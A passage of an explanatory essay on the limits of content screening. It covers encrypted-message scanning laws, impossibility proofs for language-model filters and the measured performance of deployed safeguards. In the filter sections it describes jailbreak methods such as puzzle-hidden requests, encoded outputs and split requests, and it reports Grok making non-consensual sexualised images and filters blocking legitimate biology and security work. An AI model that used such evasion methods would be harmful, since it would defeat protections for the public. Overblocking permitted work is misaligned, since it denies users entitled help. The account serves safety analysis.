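More computing power cannot settle which rule is right. Napster needed a faster way to recognise songs and had one within months, but a faster phone that checked more pictures would still report its owner. Engineers can help satisfy the weaker rule by making false matches rarer and lists easier to audit, but they cannot guarantee which pictures a future government will make unlawful.

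### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, allows the regulator Ofcom to order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom can also order a service to do its best to develop such technology. Signal said it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would not comply.

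On September 6, 2023, shortly before Parliament passed the bill, the minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could use the power only where "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, welcomed the statement, but the government said its policy had not changed.

Both could say this because the phrase doesn't settle the main dispute. Apple's scanner was arguably feasible and, if Apple's figures were right, extremely accurate. But an accuracy test measures how often a scanner flags the wrong picture, not whether a government will later change the list of images it searches for. The Act also requires Ofcom to consider whether an order is proportionate, and the argument about security would have to be part of that decision. Ofcom did not begin consulting on the accuracy standards until December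 2024.

### The European Union's regulation

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order services to look for child abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages. Opponents called it "Chat Control". The European Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023, and the member states eventually did too (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law.

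Parliament and EU governments were still arguing about messages that companies can read. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes a dispute over whether services may choose to scan everyone or must scan only suspects. Parliament wanted searches to require a judge's approval and cover only known abuse images. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look also for new images and for grooming, in which adults try to win children's trust in order to abuse them. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning before governments discussed their position on December 2. The next negotiations were due on December 8.

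A temporary EU law lets companies voluntarily scan messages, except those that are end-to-end encrypted. It lapsed on April 3, 2026, and the EU renewed it in July until April 2028. B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026) reports that most members of Parliament who voted opposed the renewal, but it passed because stopping it required 360 votes.

The security experts have won the political debate over encrypted messages in Brussels, at least for now, but legislators may have been more worried about surveillance or the courts than persuaded by the technical arguments.

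### What services can do without reading messages

A service that cannot read messages can still identify some spammers by how their accounts behave. WhatsApp can see how quickly a new account sends messages and whether other users block it. In 2019 it said it was banning 2 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than three-quarters of them without a recent complaint. Like Facebook's proactive rate, that share leaves out the accounts WhatsApp missed.

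Users can also report what they receive. The recipient's phone has already decrypted the message, so it can send the company a copy without weakening anyone's encryption. Reporting works well against spam and harassment, which the recipient doesn't want, but badly when two people are trading abuse images, because neither will report the other. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University surveyed a small group of online services in 2021. They generally considered user reports the most useful way to find abuse, but preferred automatic scanning for images of child sexual abuse.

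WhatsApp also checks profile and group pictures, which are not end-to-end encrypted. It sent NCMEC about 1.4 million reports in 2023, while Facebook, which could still scan most private messages, sent 17.8 million and Apple sent 267. The gap between WhatsApp and Apple suggests that the differences between companies reflect effort as well as encryption. Facebook's Messenger began encrypting personal chats by default in December 2023, and NCMEC counted about 7 million fewer incidents in 2024, which it attributed partly to that change. Nobody knows how many of the missing reports would have led the police to a child.

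The claim that nobody can scan encrypted messages for the authorities without weakening security has held so far. Apple made the most serious attempt to disprove it and gave up. There is less evidence here than for spam or copyright, because nobody has run a carefully designed scanner long enough to find out whether governments would misuse it. The broader claim that services cannot screen at all if messages are encrypted has failed. Services can screen without reading messages, but this works much better against spam than against people who trade abuse images.

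## Proofs that no filter for language models can be perfect

Companies that run chatbots can read every message, so encryption does not prevent them from screening. But computer scientists have tried to prove mathematically that screening must sometimes fail. Their theorems concern language models, the software that chatbots such as ChatGPT use to write text in response to a user's prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

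A company can use an input filter to block prompts before they reach the model, use an output filter to check answers before the user sees them, or train the model itself to refuse. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that filters are popular because changing one in response to a new jailbreak is much cheaper than retraining the model.

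### Rules about meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish rules about wording from rules about meaning. Software can easily check whether a text contains a word from a list, but whether code is malicious depends on what it does when run. They apply Rice's theorem (1953) to detecting malicious code. The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

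A program could search for a solution to an equation and delete the user's files if it finds one. A filter can determine whether this program is harmful only by determining whether the search will ever succeed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer every question of this kind.

The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real ones. They point out that predicting a program's behavior is also hard in practice, especially when its author is trying to hide it.

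Their second result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answers into any code a user asks for, and that the filter checks only the answer. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in a code that the user can read, so a filter that had to block every forbidden answer in every possible code would have to block everything. The authors accept that this proof does not cover filters that also read the prompt, because such filters may detect the user's request for the code.

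Glukhov and colleagues also describe users who request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble something harmful from them. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect the combination. But the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which limits how much the model has helped. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat the matter as a security problem and adopt measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They recommend these additional kinds of screening because they do not expect a better classifier to be enough.

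### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the safeguard inside the model. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before the user types anything. Training lowers α, but a prompt changes the shares because a model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the share of P₋, much as each suspicious word raised the spam probability in Graham's filter.

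Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as P₋ would alone. The number of sentences this takes is at most about

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Here β measures how different the two sources are, sentence by sentence, and ε is how close the model's behaviour has to come to that of P₋. Suppose β is 10 and training makes the bad source 1,000 times rarer. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the prompt needs to be only 6.9/10, or 0.69, of a sentence longer. Training can therefore make bad behaviour extremely rare in ordinary use but hardly lengthen the prompt needed to trigger it.

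They tested this on Meta's Llama 2 by trying to make it disagreeable. It became so after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. β was about five times higher in the trained model than in the untrained version, so training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

The proof does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely, or if the model's good and bad sources become hard to tell apart. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so the experiments used a separately trained copy as a stand-in for the bad one. They tested disagreeableness, a manner of writing that any model can imitate, whereas working instructions for a weapon require knowledge that a developer can try to leave out of the training data. The proof also covers only the model, so a separate filter could still check the prompt.

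### A filter weaker than its model

An input filter has to read every prompt, so companies usually make it much smaller and faster than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make the filter fail. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation.

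In the best-known puzzle, from 1996, the solver squares a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. For example, if n is 77, which is 7 × 11, squaring 2 ten times in this way gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can skip most of the work. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes have hundreds of digits and there may be billions of squarings. Extra computers barely help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

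In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the filter does not have time to solve, and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time, so it recovers the request and carries it out. The filter cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones, so it cannot block them without blocking harmless ones too.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse, both exist. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle among them, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. Under these assumptions, there is some model that no such filter can protect. Ball and colleagues designed that model to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside.

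They give two answers to the objection that nobody would build such a model. An outside auditor who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model. Weaknesses that looked artificial on paper have also turned up in practice, as when a thief took more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum contract in 2016. These are good reasons to worry, but the theorem does not show that every existing model has the weakness. Quanta Magazine therefore goes too far in reporting that any safety system with fewer resources than its model "will always have vulnerabilities".

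An output filter can still check the answer to a request that gets past the input filter. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later conference version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) agree that such a filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. Their theorem concerns answers whose harm is hidden, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They construct a model and a measure of harm that defeat every efficient output filter, including filters that run for longer than the model. But they choose the measure to suit the proof, and applying it can take far longer than any filter is allowed to run. The theorem rules out an efficient output filter that works for every possible kind of harm, but it gives no estimate of how many real answers contain harm this well hidden.

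The 2025 version ended with a broader claim, that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". It argued that a filter much weaker than the model can be fooled, and that a filter as capable as the model would itself have to be made trustworthy. A company that could do that might as well use the filter in place of the model. This argument leaves out some possibilities. For example, a company might trust a capable model to give yes-or-no verdicts on another model's text without trusting it to run a customer's computer, and an attacker would then have to fool both models at once.

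The conference version has a more practical conclusion, that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internal workings. This also goes beyond what the paper proves, because showing that a filter weaker than the model can fail does not show that one as strong as the model will succeed. Access probably does help, because a model has to uncover a hidden request to obey it, and software that monitors its internal workings may be able to detect the request at that point. Companies already have this access to their own models.

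Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts, Llama Guard 2 missed 66% to 88%, depending on the disguise. Both filters are small, so their miss rates are a poor guide to what a company's best defences would miss.

### The refuted hypothesis

Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions behind these theorems, and in October 2026 another widely used assumption in computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. The hypothesis concerns problems that ask whether a list of variables can each be set to true or false so that a set of conditions is satisfied. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that solving these problems takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it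 by finding an algorithm that takes less than exponential time.

The refutation does not disprove the assumptions of Ball and colleagues, because an algorithm that takes less than exponential time can still be extremely slow. An algorithm that took 2 to the power of √n steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, yet it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, for 10,000 variables. One-way functions can exist even if such algorithms do. Someone might use one of these algorithms to attack the squaring puzzle by finding the two secret primes, but mathematicians already knew how to find them in less than exponential time.

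The new algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless a problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store.

Cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* gives the example of SIKE, an encryption method that passed early tests by NIST, the American standards agency, before researchers broke it in 2022 with about an hour of computation. A large quantum computer would break the squaring puzzle too, although cryptographers have designed other puzzles that they expect to withstand one. If every time-lock puzzle failed, the proof by Ball and colleagues would no longer work, but that would not give anyone a perfect filter.

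### Which rules a filter can enforce perfectly

A perfect filter would block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) showed in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule against forbidden text is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it.

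If an algorithm can correctly judge any text, the company can use it as the filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter could judge any text by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce the text and then checking whether the filter blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.

An algorithm can enforce a ban on a list of phrases without error, but bans on false statements of arithmetic or on programs that would perform some harmful action are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can judge every case correctly. Every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that never misses a forbidden text must block infinitely many permitted ones.

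This is less serious than it sounds, because real models stop at a maximum length and all but a finite number of those texts are longer than that. A model with a maximum length has a finite number of possible outputs, so a perfect filter exists in principle, even if only as an extremely long list of forbidden texts. But for an undecidable rule, no general method can produce the right filter for every maximum length.

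Amer and colleagues also prove that for any chosen error rate, such as one in a million, some filter catches every violation and wrongly blocks less than that share of the model's outputs in ordinary use. Some finite list of texts covers all but a millionth of what the model produces in practice, and the filter passes only the permitted texts on that list. The proof shows that such a filter exists but does not provide a way to build one.

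Perfect enforcement can be easier when a model acts as well as writes. If the rule forbids deleting files, a monitor can stop each deletion without predicting later actions, but only if it checks every action in advance and can block it. Such a monitor does not help when the harm lies in the content of a message, since sending a message is usually allowed.

### From "no perfect filter" to "no useful filter"

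In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given program is a virus. Companies have sold antivirus software ever since, and customers still prefer having it even though it misses some viruses. If these newer theorems showed that filtering language models is futile, Cohen's proof would have shown the same about antivirus software.

Proving that a filter must fail on some inputs does not show how often it will fail, and this is the weak step in the argument. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. A filter that fails on infinitely many possible inputs could still make only one mistake a year in use.

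Average error rates can understate the danger, because attackers look for the worst case rather than choosing prompts at random, as Bowers expected spammers to do, and can share whatever they find. Suppose that a service receives a billion prompts a day, that 1,000 of them are malicious, and that its filter stops 99% of those. The filter misses only 10 prompts in a billion, but if each one does $1 million of damage, the total is still $10 million a day.

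But without the filter, the damage would be $1 billion. The reply shows that companies should test filters against people who are trying to beat them, but not how well the filters would do. That depends largely on how long a jailbreak takes to find, how widely it works, and how soon the company notices. The theorems are of limited help with these questions, and measurements on real systems are more informative. Ball and colleagues do show that harmful prompts can take little computation to make, but only for a model designed to obey them.

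As with spam and child abuse images, the number of misses a company can tolerate depends on the harm. Stopping 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon might not be enough if one success could kill thousands of people.

### Detecting AI-written text

Software that tries to tell AI writing from human writing offers a test of how much an impossibility proof can predict. In March 2023, Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a proof that such detectors face a limit. They scored a detector by how often it would find a random AI text more suspicious than a random human one, so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The best possible score is

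1/2 + D − D²/2

D measures how much AI writing differs from human writing. It is 0 if AI and people are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same one. The highest score a detector can get is 0.995 when D is 0.9, and 0.595 when D is 0.1. The researchers expected D to shrink as models learned to imitate people better. They also showed that paraphrasing software got AI text past the detectors of the time.

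The formula is correct, but it does not give the value of D. Another group, led by Souradip Chakraborty, soon replied that D grows with the length of the text. Suppose that AI uses one of two wordings 60% of the time and people use it 40% of the time. A detector that relies on one such choice will be wrong 40% of the time. One that relies on the majority of 99 independent choices will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

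Early results seemed to support the pessimists. In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector that caught only 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it would flag 26 of those and 81 of the 900 human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy. Researchers at Stanford found that seven other detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers.

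Later detectors did much better, even though the models had improved too. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested four detectors on nearly 2,000 human passages and on AI versions of the same material. The best, from the company Pangram, could keep false positives to at most 1 in 200 human passages while missing very little AI text. It also continued to work well on AI text that a tool had rewritten to sound human, while one of its rivals did much worse on such text. In another 2025 study, Jenna Russell and colleagues showed 300 articles to five people who often used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been reworked to avoid detection.

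Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the results may not hold for them. There is also no clear right answer for a text that a person drafted and an AI polished. Even 1 false positive in 200 would mean 500 wrongful accusations if a university checked 100,000 honest essays, so a detector's result should not be the only evidence against a student. The detector is accurate enough to estimate how many product reviews are AI-written.

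So far, the claim that nobody can reliably detect AI-written text has held up only if "reliably" means "perfectly". The theorems about language-model filters likewise prove only that no filter can be perfect, for the models and rules that meet their assumptions. They do not measure how much harm real filters prevent, so this evidence leaves open whether filters are still worth having.

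## How filters on deployed AI models have performed

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests before releasing it in November 2022, and within days users were sharing ways around the refusals, known as jailbreaks. In December, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the world's leading AI companies could not control their AIs. In July 2023, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues showed that software could generate jailbreaks automatically, and that many jailbreaks found using freely available models also worked on ChatGPT and its rivals. They said it was unclear whether companies could ever fully fix the problem, and researchers had already spent ten years failing to fix a similar one in image recognition.

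Zou and colleagues made a strict claim about a complete fix. But the practical claim also looked strong in 2023, because anyone could copy a working jailbreak from a web forum. At the time, companies relied mainly on training the model itself to refuse.

### Filters trained from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues described a separate filter for Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. It was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. An untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use. For example, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step would have a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting ten in a row. A real attacker could try again or fill a gap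 from a textbook, so this calculation is only illustrative.

The filter starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. The model may explain high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes both allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and turns some into jailbreaks, and the researchers train two classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can add a rule and generate new examples.

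One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), this second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it hard to sell.

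The team then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and less than 5% with the classifiers. The researchers had already discarded attacks that failed against a model with no training to refuse, so the 86% does not mean that most attacks on Claude worked. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

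The paper's summary puts the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% close together, but they describe different systems. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype. The 0.38% is for the practical version, which had been tested only against automated attacks.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a filtered model online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got the model to answer all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

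### A cheaper successor

Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind on a public model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's testers kept looking for weaknesses in the original design and found four universal jailbreaks, each taking an average of 27 hours to find, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

The original design classified prompts and answers separately, but an answer can look harmless without the question. The researchers therefore tried a classifier that reads both together. Testers found a serious weakness in the new design about once per 113,000 queries, compared with once per 53,000 for the original. They found only two such weaknesses in the new design, so the real improvement could be much larger or smaller.

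Reading both together cost about 50% more than the original system. To save money, the team put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. In the final version, this is a linear probe. It takes numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is high, a stronger classifier examines the exchange and decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the probe wastes a little computing time but doesn't block anyone. The probe also relies on access to the model's internals, which Ball and colleagues recommended after proving their theorems about weak filters.

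The final system uses one-fortieth as much compute as the classifier that read everything. Combined with the earlier figures, this suggests that screening adds roughly 1% to compute, down from 23.7%. The system flagged 1 in 2,000 real exchanges (0.05%). In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Outside experts did break an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

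Almost everything such a filter flags may still be innocent. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that flags 0.05% of them stops 50,000 exchanges. Even if it catches all 100 attempts, 99.8% of its flags are wrong. But software acts on the flags, so no person has to review them, and most of the people it stops lose only an answer. That seems acceptable if it stops 100 people who want to build a weapon. Anthropic has not published the number of such people, so outsiders cannot calculate how much harm its filters prevent.

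Evading a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to a difficult multiple-choice science exam. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. A novice could not tell which of its answers were wrong. But the two attacks lowered the score by different amounts, so somebody may find an attack that lowers it less.

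### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by posing as an attacker, often in partnership with the companies. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Another leading model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

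Seven hours is about one working day, which would not deter a well-funded weapons programme. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. A long attack also gives the company more chances to notice it and close the account.

Defences against harms other than biological misuse have improved much less. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies sometimes build a filter for only one subject, and biological weapons are among the easier subjects to filter because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask about them. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the rest to how much work companies put into their defences.

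In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, although companies had made attacks slower and more expensive.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models that summer by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

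| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI's software recombined known techniques, so the test shows how well the models withstand an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The results for Claude and GPT therefore don't contradict AISI's experience that skilled people eventually get through.

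Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead, so a strong filter on one model protects the public only from misuse of abilities that its poorly defended rivals lack. FAR.AI says other companies already defend against every weakness it found, which suggests that the companies with weaker defences have not tried hard enough.

### Grok's pictures of undressed people

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of his social network X can give it instructions in a public post. In late December 2025, many began asking it to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Computer Weekly reports that the group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the following week. It found that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

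X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this turned unlawful images into "a premium service" but also proved that X could move quickly when it wanted to (The Week, *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. On January 12, Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

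Two days later Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts led to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately", as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026). This described the events poorly, since most users had simply asked for the pictures.

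X then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. According to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools as scrutiny of Grok*, the restriction applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X was therefore relying on the location blocking that Yahoo had called impossible in 2000. The restriction reportedly covered the Grok account that replies to public posts but not the separate Grok assistant on X. Taylor Wessing notes that on the morning of January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

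Reuters tested the restrictions more thoroughly. Nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, often warning it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of the month. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in large numbers.

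X released an image tool with weak safeguards, then added better ones in under three weeks when governments threatened the company, mostly where the public could see the results. X had not argued that it could not screen these pictures.

### Filters for copyrighted text

A chatbot can also do harm by repeating something it learned in training. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and gave the court 100 examples of ChatGPT's underlying model reproducing *Times* articles nearly word for word. OpenAI called this "a rare bug" and said the newspaper had manipulated the prompts to get those results.

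Screening for copied text is more like hash matching than like judging whether an answer is dangerous, because software can compare the output with a known original. Since 2022, GitHub has offered a setting that blocks suggestions from its coding assistant if a stretch of about 150 characters matches public code. Like Content ID, this filter cannot determine whether the user has a right to copy the passage.

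Courts have begun to take these filters into account. Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude would reproduce song lyrics. In an agreement the court approved in January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards, apply them to new models and respond when the publishers reported a failure. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a separate case, brought by authors, that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use. He noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and that the authors did not allege that any had reached users.

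The filters are far from complete. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford reported on attempts to extract whole books from commercial models. After jailbreaking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim. They recovered about 4% of it from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Without a jailbreak, they recovered 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Few readers would go to so much trouble for a novel they could buy for a few dollars, so these results are little help in estimating how many sales authors lose.

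Even a perfect output filter might not satisfy copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs. It held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, which an output filter would not remove.

### What the filters cost legitimate users

Anthropic's most heavily filtered model has been Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with filters for biology and cybersecurity. When a filter flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it, so the user still gets a response, much as a video usually stays online after a Content ID claim. Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That limit is much higher than the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues reported for a filter limited to weapons.

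Three days after the launch, the American government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to keep foreigners from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The concern was a jailbreak that Amazon had reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic said the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work.

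The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic conceded that it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

Many of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests to be surer of catching similar dangerous ones, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also blocks some work that it knows to be legitimate, including penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. A hired tester and a criminal may type identical requests, and a classifier cannot determine from the text which of them has permission. Because an older model handles the blocked requests, Fable 5 performed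 only about as well as that model on tests of hacking skill, according to Anthropic's system card, so defenders hoping to use its greater ability got little from it.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so someone asking about a blood test would get an answer from a weaker model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which reduced these substitutions by about 85%. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules, and the company admitted that it was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Such research can involve growing dangerous viruses to make vaccines, or studying venom to find medicines such as the blood pressure drug captopril, which came from work on snake venom.

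Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports fewer false positives from the model's filters than Fable 5 had at launch, and no jailbreak of critical severity. The filters still blocked some harmless work.

Anthropic also vets customers for some access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the stronger safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos. Vetting gives the company information that a classifier lacks about whether a customer has permission to do the work. But it favours established institutions over students and independent researchers, and an approved customer could still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

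### Models that anyone can download

All these filters run on the provider's computers. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without a filter. AISI reports that users can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies already downloaded. Davies estimated that models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break.

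A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well on openly available protein models, but that someone might be able to restore the missing ability with further training.

In July 2026 AISI found that two of the best downloadable models, China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. A filter on the newest closed model may therefore keep a new hacking ability from criminals for only about half a year. That delay is still useful if software companies use the same ability in that time to find and fix their own weaknesses. It helps much less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare.

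When a company runs the model itself and has invested heavily in filters, as several have for weapons, the claim that it cannot stop its chatbot from producing harmful output is true only in the sense that some still gets through. Skilled testers can still get past the filters, but it takes them far longer than in 2023. The newest weapons filters cost little to run and block few ordinary users, while the broader filters on Fable 5 have been much more of a burden for biologists and security researchers. The claim that companies cannot stop harmful output has so far held for models that anyone can download. It is not yet clear whether copyright filters work well enough, because the companies have not published how often copied text gets past them in ordinary use.

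## Current claims that people cannot oversee AI at scale

A chatbot filter checks one exchange at a time, but many companies now also use AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Someone has to notice when an agent does something harmful. People who doubt that this can work at scale say that agents produce more text than anyone can read, that human reviewers stop paying attention, or that the work is too hard to judge and the agent may hide its mistakes. These are separate claims. For example, faster reading helps with the amount of text, but it doesn't help a reviewer who cannot tell good research from bad.

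### Too much to read

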